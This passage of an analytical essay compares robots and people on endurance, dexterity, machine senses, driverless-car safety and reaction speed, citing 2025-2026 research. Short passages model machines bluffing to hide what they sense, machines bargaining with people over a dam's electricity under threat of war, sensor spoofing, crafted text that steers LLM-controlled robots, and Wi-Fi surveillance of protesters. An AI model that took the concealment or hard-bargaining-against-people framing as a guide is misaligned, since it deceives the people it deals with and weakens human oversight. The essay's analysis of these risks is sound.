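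Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built the winning sprinter, told Yicai Global in *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) that current humanoids perform at only 60 points out of 100. He thinks the remaining 40 depend on fine-tuned control that stays stable over long periods.

A person could not outrun a robot like this on open ground. In a building full of corners, it would be much less of a threat as a pursuer because it can't brake or turn sharply, but for the same reason it would be more of a hazard to anyone standing at the end of a corridor.

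### Endurance, energy and repair

A machine doesn't tire as a runner does, but it runs out of energy. Someone who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses about 116 watts on average. A kilogram of body fat stores roughly 9 kilowatt-hours, some 30 times as much as a kilogram of good lithium-ion battery. Muscles waste about three-quarters of their energy as heat and electric motors waste much less, but a kilogram of fat still provides about nine times as much mechanical work as a kilogram of battery.

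A humanoid robot that uses 500 watts while working would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in four hours. The same amount of energy would keep a person going for about 17 hours. At a contest in Ancient Olympia, robots sometimes froze for a battery change, according to Value the Markets' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia*. But changing a battery takes far less time than a night's sleep. With a steady supply of fresh batteries, a robot could in principle be on duty for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as someone with an ordinary job.

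A robot can keep working only if it doesn't break, and its hands are a weak point because they have many small moving parts and keep bumping into things. Tianji Intelligence (2026), a robot manufacturer, rates its new hand for a million grasps without a load. A hand that closed ten times a minute would reach that number in about 42 working weeks of 40 hours, or in about ten weeks if it ran nonstop. Gripping real objects would probably wear it out sooner. Tacta Systems (2026) promises that a hand it plans to deploy in early 2027 will last millions of cycles under factory conditions, but this is the company's own claim and has yet to be shown in customers' factories.

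The human body is better than a robot at maintaining itself. A hand lasts for decades of manual work, closing its own cuts and thickening its skin where a tool rubs. But a robot is easier to restore after serious damage, provided somebody has the parts and can install them. A technician can fit it with a new hand, while a person who loses a finger usually loses it for good.

Short competitions show little about how often a robot would break down in daily use. At the August games, practical contests such as tidying a home lasted up to 20 or 30 minutes. A human shift lasts about eight hours, and factories want machines that run for thousands of hours between failures. Small error rates also add up. A robot that completes each step of a job 99 percent of the time will complete ten steps in a row about 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only about 37 percent.

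### How a hand holds a glass

Suppose two fingers pinch a glass and lift it. Friction holds the glass up, and the friction at each finger can be at most μ*N*, where *N* is the force with which each finger squeezes and μ is a number that is higher for grippier surfaces. Together the fingers provide at most 2μ*N* of friction, so to hold a glass of weight *W*, each must press with a force of at least *W*/(2μ).

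A half-kilogram glass weighs about 4.9 newtons. To hold it between two fingers when it is dry and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with 4.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each finger needs about 12 newtons, which is more than the 10 newtons Tianji Intelligence gives as its hand's rated fingertip force. The hand has to press hard enough to keep the glass from slipping but not so hard that it cracks, and neither limit is easy to see.

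*TacO* (2026), a comparison of touch sensors, tested a robot on picking up objects whose weight the camera couldn't reveal. Control programs that used only vision tended to close the gripper to an average width for both light and heavy objects, while programs with touch learned a different width for each.

People solve this problem by feeling the object start to slip. Some nerve endings in the fingers respond to the tiny vibrations this causes, and the grip tightens before the object falls. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also measure stretch and force. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes the human body as an imprecise machine that does precise work because of its rich feedback.

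An experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden shows how much dexterity depends on touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With anaesthetised fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long, although her mind was unchanged and her muscles still worked. This is close to a direct test of equal intelligence in an unequal body, and the body mattered a great deal. She still lit the match, so a good mind can make up for some missing sensation if it has time.

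Robot hands are catching up with human hands in joints and sensor density. Nakamura reports that a new hand from the company 1X can move in 25 independent ways, against about 27 for a human hand. Researchers in Shanghai built a palm with 181,000 sensing units per square centimetre, about 754 times the density in human skin according to Infostart's *Ilyen robotkezet eddig még nem láthattunk* (2025). The palm identified objects by touch with 88 percent accuracy. So too few joints or low sensor density no longer explains why robots are clumsy.

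### Brooks on missing touch data

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks robots lack the touch data they need to become dexterous. Machine learning has done very well with speech, images and text, but in each case, he argues, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that kept the important parts, using what people already knew from building telephones and cameras and from writing things down. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids on videos of people at work, and a video of someone buttoning a shirt doesn't contain the forces on the fingertips. Brooks concludes that these robots will not become dexterous, and that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people within decades.

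Brooks has a stake in this because his company, which sells wheeled warehouse robots, competes for the same investors. He also exaggerates how much special preparation images need. For camera images, this mostly means keeping neighbouring pixels next to each other and using a network that applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture.

The most awkward evidence for Brooks to explain involves his colleague Benjie Holson, whose criticisms of robot training he quotes with approval. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter, using a key and peeling an orange, that he expected to defeat existing methods. In the IEEE Spectrum version, he wrote that peeling the orange needs fingertip actions that are both forceful and precise. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 with simple two-fingered grippers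 and no force sensors. In a passage quoted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, Holson admitted that he had been wrong to think the tasks needed force feedback or many-fingered hands.

Cameras on the robot's wrists seem to have substituted for touch. Holson told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that such a camera can show the rubber on the fingers bending and the object giving way, and that software can infer the force from those images. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the camera can show the knife flexing and the bread squashing.

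A robot that completes a task once may not do it reliably. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 percent. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. He then set harder challenges, including fitting a duvet cover, which allow the robot up to ten times as long as he takes. His *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* describes today's robots as combining a three-year-old's dexterity with a computer's patience.

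Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) tested the dispute fairly directly in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*. They trained the same kind of program on the same demonstrations and changed only what it could sense. Every version had one camera on the scene and another with a view from the robot's position. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 60 attempts.

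| Task | No wrist camera or touch | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Wrist cameras replaced some of what touch provides, as Holson said, but the robot did better with touch in all three tasks. The difference was clear for the bag and the whiteboard but could be due to chance for the plug. Touch made no difference for placing a rigid block in plain view. The experiment used one robot and one type of sensor, so the exact percentages may not apply to others. *Dex-X* (2026) found a similar pattern when a robot hand picked up a cube. The hand succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts with sight and touch, but only 11 without touch.

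Brooks is therefore right that touch matters, but he may be wrong that it needs its own way of preparing data. Yang and colleagues turned the readings from their touch pads into small grey pictures and fed them to a network that other researchers had trained on photographs. That worked, although other results suggest that better preparation would help a lot. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that, in simulated tasks, a program that had first learned to interpret touch signals succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for one that received them raw and 21 percent for one without touch. According to Infobae's *El “touch dreaming”, la técnica de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a humanoid from Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch had a 30 percent higher success rate when it learned to predict its next touch readings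 than when it used raw touch data.

Adding touch sensors to a robot doesn't necessarily make it more dexterous. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several recent methods on six everyday tasks and found that adding touch didn't meaningfully improve performance. They suspect that the sensors covered too little of the hand and that the programs had trouble using touch data to choose the right movement. For example, a person turns a doorknob until the latch gives, whether that takes 45 degrees or 60, but a robot with touch sensors may detect the latch and still not respond to it.

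### Is the gap in the body or in the control software?

A better mind might fix a failure caused by a robot's software, but it can only work around one caused by the robot's body. One way to tell which caused a failure is to have a person control the same robot.

The training data of Yang and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. People had to demonstrate each task on the robot before the program could learn it, and the researchers counted how many demonstrations succeeded. For inserting the plug, 202 out of 231 did, or 87 percent, while the best program managed 50 percent. For the whiteboard, the figures were 95 and 72 percent. The gap was much smaller for the bag, where the demonstrators reached 86 percent and the program with touch reached 82. On the first two tasks, the gripper could evidently do much more than the software had it do, though the comparison favors the people,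 who may have seen and felt things that the program could not.

Other limits are physical. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a shirt the right way out because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. A more intelligent robot with the same gripper would still not have fit it into the sleeve, although it might have thought to ask for a tool. In one simulated balancing task, the same touch-learning method succeeded 68 percent of the time with one commercial robot hand and 36 percent with another.

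Even the software gap might not close when general intelligence becomes equal. People can't explain how they keep a bicycle upright, and a brilliant person who has never held a violin plays it badly. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left motor skill out of their definition, so a machine could meet it and still handle objects badly. But a machine with equal general intelligence would be able to learn, including from its own mistakes, and to notice when, for example, a door opens the other way. That should help most in unfamiliar places, where today's robots do worst.

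| Ability | Ahead in 2026 | What equal intelligence would change |
|---|---|---|
| Running on a prepared track | Robots; settled | Nothing |
| Jumping from a standstill | Robots, in their best attempts | Very little |
| Stopping and recovering balance | People | Some, if the robot could practise |
| Lifting while standing on two legs | People | Very little |
| Handling varied objects | People | A good deal, up to the limits of the hand |
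| Working in unfamiliar places | People | Probably most of the gap |
| Hours on duty each week | Robots, with fresh batteries and few breakdowns | Nothing |
| Years of service without new parts | People | Nothing |

The advantages listed for people may not last, because engineers can redesign a robot's body but can't change the human body much. Lightning got longer legs between April and August. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide for a sleeve, and the company expects to fix that in the next version. The robot record for the standing long jump nearly quadrupled in a year. Touch and durability have improved more slowly than running. Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

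## What machine senses add

Robots still have a poorer sense of touch than people, but machines can see in the dark, measure distances to within a few centimetres and watch a whole street at once. These are different abilities with different uses, though people tend to call them all "better senses".

A machine may detect signals people can't, such as infrared light, ultrasound or radar echoes. It may also have finer resolution, which lets it tell apart things that look or sound the same to a person. A healthy eye can separate two points about 3 centimetres apart at 100 metres, and a camera with a long lens can separate points much closer together.

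A machine may also have *wider coverage* in space or time. People see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their view, and their attention wanders. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres without looking at the road. Cameras around a car cover every direction for as long as they have power.

Finally, machines can pool readings from many sensors. If *N* sensors have independent errors of typical size σ, the error of their average is about σ/√*N*, so a hundred sensors that are each off by a metre can locate something to within about 10 centimetres. But sensors often share a source of error, such as fog. If the errors of any two sensors have a correlation of ρ, the average is off by about σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*). With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of the hundred sensors is off by about 33 centimetres, and adding more sensors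 would barely help.

### Lidar, heat and radio

Lidar measures distance by firing short pulses of laser light and timing the echoes. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds came from something 30 metres away. Repeating this in many directions gives a three-dimensional map. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as by day.

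A thermal camera works without a light source because warm objects give off infrared radiation. Human skin radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.5 micrometres, more than ten times longer than any light the eye can see. A person therefore stands out against a cold background in total darkness. Thermal cameras can't see through walls, and even ordinary window glass blocks most of this radiation.

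Radio waves pass through many walls. A Wi-Fi receiver picks up the direct signal from a router along with fainter copies that bounced off walls, furniture and people. These copies strengthen the signal if they arrive in step with it and weaken it if they arrive out of step. In the 6-gigahertz band the waves are about 5 centimetres long, so a leg that moves little more than a centimetre can switch a copy from strengthening the signal to weakening it. Someone walking through a room therefore changes the signal in a pattern that depends on how they walk.

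In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) used this pattern to identify people who weren't carrying any device. Many Wi-Fi devices regularly send the router a summary of how its signal reached them, which helps the router aim its signal. They send this unencrypted, so anyone in range can record it without the network's password. The researchers recorded 197 volunteers walking through a room and got usable data from 161. After training on 80 percent of the ordinary walks, their program identified the walker in the rest with 99.5 percent accuracy. It also worked reliably when people carried a backpack or a crate. When given recordings of the empty room, it almost never picked the person who had just left or was about to enter, so it wasn't merely recognising the room's conditions at the time.

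The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where the researchers work, overstated the result in its announcement, *The Spy Who Came in from the WiFi* (2025), which says the method works regardless of perspective and creates an image comparable to a camera's. The program classifies lists of numbers and never makes a picture. It worked from each of four positions when it had trained on data from that position, but its accuracy mostly fell below 5 percent when it had trained on data from another.

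The volunteers also avoided skirts, heels and baggy clothes. Each took part for no more than an hour, so the program probably never had to recognise anyone on a different day. It always had to choose one of the volunteers, so the experiment couldn't measure how often it would mistake a stranger for one of them.

Changing the room may be less of a problem for Wi-Fi sensing than changing the angle. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) describes a system that subtracts the reflections from walls and furniture, leaving mainly those from the human body. The system was about 87 percent accurate in each of three places when trained only on data from the other two.

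Wi-Fi can even pick up a heartbeat, because the chest moves slightly with each beat. In *PulseFi*, Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka (2025) put people between two cheap Wi-Fi devices and kept only the changes in the signal at normal pulse rates. They tested the method on 7 people and on existing recordings of 118 others, and report accuracy comparable to or better than costlier systems with several antennas. But breathing moves the chest much more than the heart does, and the signal becomes weak and noisy when the devices are far apart. The filter also removes anything above 130 beats per minute, so it would miss a pulse raised above that by exercise or fear.

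### Reading a pulse from video

An ordinary camera can measure a pulse. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour slightly, as *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* explains. People can't see the change, but software can find it by comparing many video frames. The camera uses the same visible light as the eye, so its advantage here is finer resolution.

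Researchers have mostly tested video-based measurement of vital signs on people who were sitting or lying still. Pstras, Okupnik and colleagues (2025), in *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, filmed 35 healthy, seated volunteers with a smartphone on a tripod. *Clinical validation of video-based vital sign monitoring in the intensive care unit* used 60-second video clips, which are long enough to follow a patient's condition but too long to catch a brief reaction to a question.

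The method does worse outside such settings. In *Advancing remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) to facilitate cardiac monitoring in naturalistic settings*, movement, dim light and darker skin all made the measurements less accurate. Better lighting improved accuracy most for people with darker skin. A robot trying to read the pulse of someone walking past at dusk would probably get an inaccurate reading.

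### What a hidden card is worth

When two minds are equal, the one with worse senses can't make up for them by thinking harder, as a simple card game shows. A robot and a person play equally well, and each puts one chip in the pot. A face-down card is equally likely to be red, which wins for the robot, or black, which wins for the person. The robot can give up its chip or raise by adding another. If it raises, the person can either give up or add a chip too, in which case they turn the card over.

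The game is fair if neither player can see the card, because the person matches every raise and the robot wins two chips as often as it loses two. It is also fair if both can see the card, because each player gives up at once when the colour is wrong for them.

Now suppose that only the robot can see the card, because the ink shows through in infrared. Its best strategy is to raise whenever the card is red and to bluff a third of the time when it is black. One raise in four is then a bluff, which makes matching and giving up equally good for the person. The person's best reply is to match two-thirds of the raises. With a red card, the robot wins 2 chips two-thirds of the time and 1 chip otherwise, or 5/3 on average. With a black card, it loses 1 on average whether it bluffs or not. Its expected gain per game is therefore

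½ × 5/3 − ½ × 1 = 1/3 of a chip.

After 300 games, the robot will on average be about 100 chips ahead of an equally clever person. Better reasoning wouldn't help the person, because their strategy is already the best available to someone who can't see the card. But the robot profits only if it sometimes bluffs to conceal what it sees. If it never bluffed, the person would fold after every raise, and the game would be fair.

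A free extra sensor can't make someone acting alone worse off on average, provided they interpret it correctly, since they could always ignore it. This follows from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s, which showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when somebody could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first.

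The extra sensor may still be useless, because information is valuable only if it might change what somebody does. For example, suppose a driver is approaching a parked van that has a one in ten chance of hiding a deep pothole. Slowing down costs $1 in time, and hitting the pothole costs $50 in repairs. Without a sensor, the driver should always slow down, because driving on would cost $5 on average. A perfect sensor would cut the average cost from $1 to 10 cents, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would cut it to 68 cents. But a sensor that is right only 80 percent of the time saves nothing, because even when it reports a clear road, the risk of a pothole is high enough that the driver should slow down anyway.

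Seeing more can put a machine at a disadvantage, because others may act differently if they know what it can see. For example, a robot might own a sealed box that is equally likely to be empty or to hold something worth $100 to the robot and $120 to a buyer. If neither can see inside, they can trade at $55 and each gain $5 on average. If the buyer knows that the robot can see inside, they won't trade, and both lose that gain. This is because the robot would sell a full box only for $100 or more, but a buyer who paid $100 for a box that might be empty would lose $40 on average.

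But if the buyer doesn't know that the robot can sense what is in the box, the robot can sell it for $55 when it is empty and keep it when it is full. This gains the robot $27.50 on average and costs the buyer the same amount. Telling people what a machine can sense therefore protects them, even if they can't sense it themselves.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer the best evidence of what machine senses do in practice. They sense in all directions and their attention is steady, but their intelligence is narrow. A car that handles a busy junction well can't do most of what a person can.

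Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance, they were in 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been, and in 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The cars were in about 3 of these serious crashes, while Waymo would have expected about 58 with human drivers. The reduction in injuries varied a good deal by type of crash.

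| Crashes with any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. A car waiting at a red light may detect a vehicle approaching from behind but have no room to avoid it.

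The human baseline covers all drivers in the same areas, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo weights it towards the districts where its own cars drive most. None of these cities gets much snow. Waymo lacked the data to adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than the human baseline.

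These are the company's own calculations, though they follow the method of a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, separately analyzed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer with injuries. The overall figure is based on only 64 crashes and varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

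It is much harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better senses, because Waymo's cars also never drink or text, and they may drive more cautiously than people do. Suppose, for illustration, that half of people's injury crashes resulted from drink, drowsiness or inattention. A driver with ordinary eyes who was always sober and alert would have 50 injury crashes for every 100 that people have now, while Waymo's cars have about 18. Most of the improvement would come from staying sober and alert, and the rest from some combination of lidar, quick reactions and caution.

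Nobody can replace this guess with a good measurement yet. Waymo tests how its software avoids collisions using a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. But it can't work out a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A cleaner test would run the same driving software with and without the information that human eyes couldn't supply.

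The crash record shows that a machine with narrow intelligence can be much safer at a dangerous task than people with far more general intelligence. It is evidence that good sensing and steady attention can reduce accidents, but it provides little evidence about whether these advantages give a machine power over anyone, because other drivers are mostly trying to avoid a collision too.

### Sensing without understanding

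A machine with a camera still has to work out what is in the scene it records. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the share of visual errors may differ in ordinary use. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try.

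Other tests suggest that seeing is a weak point. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual tasks by cause. Misperceiving what was visible accounted for 53 percent, and failing to infer something not shown, such as a person's motives, for 41 percent. Only 5 percent were errors of logic. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions in an image, three people averaged 96.1 percent and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent.

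Models are already better than people at some kinds of seeing. On questions in *FlowBench* (2026) that required judging an actual distance, people were right 71.3 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions. People's main mistake was failing to update their picture of the scene after something moved.

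A machine with human-level general intelligence would presumably interpret an ordinary scene about as well as a person, so many of these failures would disappear. But it wouldn't automatically know what an unfamiliar signal, such as a radio reflection, means. Todt and colleagues can identify people from such reflections but don't know exactly how a person's walk produces the readings.

Signals from the body are even harder to interpret as evidence of what somebody is thinking. A person's pulse may rise because they are lying, but also because they are afraid, are in love or have just climbed the stairs. If 60 percent of liars and 40 percent of honest people had a raised pulse under questioning, and one person in ten was lying, then 60 liars and 360 honest people in a group of 1,000 would have a raised pulse. Only one in seven of the people with a raised pulse would be lying. A more accurate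 pulse sensor wouldn't fix this, because a raised pulse is only weakly linked to lying.

Sensors can also fail or be deceived. Fog and heavy rain scatter lidar's light, and mud can cover a camera. Someone can also spoof a sensor by feeding it false signals. A well-timed laser pulse, for instance, can make lidar register an obstacle that isn't there. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) list spoofing among the ways AI systems with physical bodies could cause harm. They also warn that someone could design a scene or text to make a robot controlled by a language model respond dangerously.

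Having several kinds of sensor helps because radar can contradict a false lidar reading, but the machine still has to decide which one to rely on. If it relies on the lidar, anyone with the right laser could stop it in the road. If it relies on the radar, it might hit something that only the lidar detected.

### Being seen without seeing

Machines can sense people in many ways that those people don't notice, which gives whoever controls the machines power that doesn't depend on strength. Perlo and colleagues point out that security cameras stay in one place, while robots can follow people around and carry many sensors into their homes. They worry that officials or companies could track people's movements day and night and use what they learned to suppress dissent.

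Todt and colleagues describe how this might happen to protesters, who often leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked. An observer could use the signals from a person's phone on ordinary days to learn which walking pattern is theirs, then recognise that pattern at a protest when the phone is absent. For now this is a fairly impractical way to spy on people, and KIT acknowledges that hacking a security camera or a video doorbell would be easier.

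Such a system would make many mistakes in a crowd. If it wrongly matched even 0.5 percent of strangers, a search for 10 protesters among 100,000 passers-by would produce about 500 false matches. A fair court would find the resulting list of about 510 names nearly useless, but a government willing to arrest innocent people might find it good enough.

Surveillance also weakens Hobbes's argument that nobody is strong enough to be safe from secret plots and alliances, because these are much harder to form under constant observation. A ruler who could see every meeting would have less to fear from people who were just as clever and far more numerous, even if the machines watching them were weak and couldn't move.

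In a negotiation, the most valuable thing to know is usually the worst deal the other side would accept. If a seller would take $60 and a buyer would pay $80, they might settle near $70 when neither knows the other's limit. A buyer who knew the seller's limit could offer $61 and refuse to go higher. The seller might reject that out of pride, or bluff in return, but would be bargaining at a disadvantage. A sensor that detected the seller's pulse from their face couldn't reveal the $60 limit, but months of recorded conversations, bank visits and quarrels about money might reveal it quite accurately.

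The same is true of the bargain over the dam's electricity. When the two sides were evenly matched, they could settle on any share for the machines between 40 and 60 percent. If the machines could see exactly how much the people would give up to avoid war, they could hold out for nearly 60. This advantage might even make war less likely, because the machines would be less likely to demand too much by mistake. But the people would lose most of what they might have gained from a peaceful settlement, unless they could use similar sensors to learn as much about the machines.

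## Reaction time and speed of thought

Knowing something early helps a machine little if it can't act in time. People often call machines fast without saying which kind of speed they mean. *Reaction time* is the delay between an event and the start of a response, such as pulling a hand off a hot pan. *Speed of deliberation* is how quickly a mind works through a problem for which it has no ready response. *Speed of movement* is how quickly a body carries out a response once it has begun. A machine can have some of these kinds of speed without the others. A mousetrap reacts and moves within milliseconds without deliberating, and a chess program deliberates very quickly but can't physically move the pieces.

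### Reflexes

A person takes about 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and slightly less when the signal is a sound. Practice can't shorten this by much, because the eye needs time to turn light into nerve signals, the brain has to recognise them and choose a movement, the command takes roughly 15 milliseconds to travel down the arm, and the muscle has to build up force. A sprinter who starts within 100 milliseconds of the gun is charged with a false start, on the assumption that nobody can hear it and respond that quickly. Spinal reflexes take only about 30 to 50 milliseconds, but each does one simple thing, such as tightening a suddenly stretched muscle.

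A robot's delays add up in a similar way. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may not record an event for up to 33 milliseconds, and then the computer has to interpret the picture and the motors have to respond. If the computer is in a data centre 2,000 kilometres away, the round trip through optical fibre adds at least 20 milliseconds. A control loop's rate also differs from its latency. A controller may send a new command every 2 milliseconds but base it on a picture taken 20 milliseconds earlier.

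During a delay in reacting, a moving object travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 metres per second, it travels 2 metres in 200 milliseconds and 0.1 metres in 10 milliseconds.

But however quickly it reacts, the vehicle still needs distance to brake. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, that distance is 10²/(2 × 8), or about 6.3 metres. The total stopping distance is therefore about 8.3 metres with the slower reaction and 6.4 metres with the faster one, so reacting 20 times as fast shortens the stop by less than a quarter. The gain is larger compared with a surprised driver, who may take a full second to start braking and would need about 16 metres to stop. Faster reactions could not have stopped the sprinting robots that hit the wall in Beijing, because they had no brakes.

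### Fast controllers and slow planners

Many robots use one program to move and another to think. The movement controller can be tiny. The one in a racing drone that beat human champions in 2025 had three layers of 64 artificial neurons, few enough that a small chip could run the whole network 500 times a second.

A program that can reason about an unfamiliar scene is slow because it is large. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. To produce each word or fragment of a word, the computer has to read nearly all the parameters from memory. If a robot's onboard computer can read 200 gigabytes a second, each fragment takes 70 milliseconds, and a plan 100 fragments long takes 7 seconds. A robot that waited for a new plan before correcting its balance would fall.

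Helix, which the robot company Figure announced in February 2025, ran a model of this size 7 to 9 times a second and a much smaller movement controller 200 times a second. To save time, the large model sent the controller a list of numbers instead of sentences. A later version added a balance controller that runs 1,000 times a second. *Ultra Instinct* (2025) argues that assistants able to keep up with ordinary life will need new designs with extremely little delay, because they must process large amounts of sound and video as it arrives.

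A robot built this way can react faster than a person but deliberate more slowly. Suppose a ball rolls into the road in front of a delivery robot. The controller can brake for the ball in a small fraction of a second. A person would realise almost at once that a child may follow the ball, but the robot's planner might need several seconds to reach the same conclusion. Until it does, the controller keeps following the previous plan. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, a robot covers about 19 centimetres between updates if its planner runs eight times a second, but more than 10 metres if the planner needs 7 seconds.

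Even if the robot were as intelligent as a human, in the sense of giving equally good answers, it would still reach those answers only after this delay.

### Drone races

Drone racing is a fairly good test of reaction time because people and computers can fly the same aircraft. Human pilots steer by radio while wearing a headset that shows video from the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports races between a self-flying drone called Swift and three human champions. The drones had the same weight, shape and motors, and each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates.

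Swift took 40 milliseconds to respond to what it sensed, while expert pilots took an average of 220 milliseconds. At 22 metres per second, about the top speed on that track, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220 milliseconds.

This large advantage produced only a modest lead. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, and it would win at least that many about one time in five if the two sides were evenly matched. The timings are better evidence that it was faster. Swift flew the fastest race by half a second, and its lap times varied less than the pilots'. Eight of its ten losses involved hitting a gate or the other drone, and it was slower in the other two.

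Quick reactions also explain only part of Swift's speed. On average, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots, about a quarter of that half-second lead. It gained much of the rest by taking tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to plan over a longer stretch of the course, whereas pilots plan at most one gate ahead.

Knowing what comes next can make up for a good deal of reaction delay. A pilot with a delay of 220 milliseconds can fly through a gate at high speed because the gate doesn't move. The champions had a week to practise on the course, so they could begin a turn before they saw that they needed to.

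Swift also had a motion sensor, while the pilots sat on the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. Swift had a map of the gates, and the researchers had tuned its training with about 50 seconds of flight data from the same track. The pilots' cameras were faster, sending 120 pictures a second compared with 30 for Swift's. The pilots also coped much better with surprises. They could carry on after a crash if the drone could still fly, which Swift hadn't learned to do, and a change in lighting could make Swift's vision fail.

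Swift raced in a laboratory that its own researchers controlled, but in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 the organisers designed both the drones and the track, as TU Delft points out. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the university's winning entry, which had a motion sensor and a single camera taking 90 pictures a second. Its network sent commands straight to the motors and could change a command from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds, though the motors took longer to change speed.

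The pictures still arrived 17 milliseconds late. At its top speed of 28 metres per second, the drone would travel about half a metre in that time. The software therefore worked out where the drone had been when it took each picture, then used later readings from the motion sensor to estimate its current position. In simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, partly because its opponents failed to finish. It completed its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, compared with 19.14 for the faster time in the race for third place. The official results list no time for the human pilot in either of those heats, and no time for either side in the final. In two other heats, people beat AI drones that also recorded no time.

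Flying faster made the drone less reliable. Its most cautious controller completed 88 percent of 43 flights, while the faster controller that won the time trial completed 5 of 7. The drone had the positions of the gates in advance and couldn't detect other drones. In a separate race with four drones, it caught up with a slower one and crashed into it.

The following year, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone in a best-of-nine final on a course he knew by heart (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). The AI drone hit a gate in the deciding race and couldn't recover (DRONELIFE, 2026).

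### Table tennis

Unlike a race course, which stays the same from lap to lap, a table tennis opponent tries to be unpredictable. A ball that averages 15 metres per second over 4 metres arrives in about 270 milliseconds. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, elite players need roughly 230 milliseconds to respond, which would leave them about 40 milliseconds to move. They can return the ball because they start moving before the opponent hits it, using clues such as stance and racket angle.

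Sony's robot arm, Ace, responds in 20.2 milliseconds. Sony AI says 10.2 milliseconds of this is the delay in perceiving the ball. Nine cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second. Three other sensors record only changes in brightness, which lets them follow motion in less than a millisecond.

Sony limited Ace's other advantages. The Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) reports that the engineers kept the arm's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, because it would be easy to build a machine that hit the ball too hard for anyone to return.

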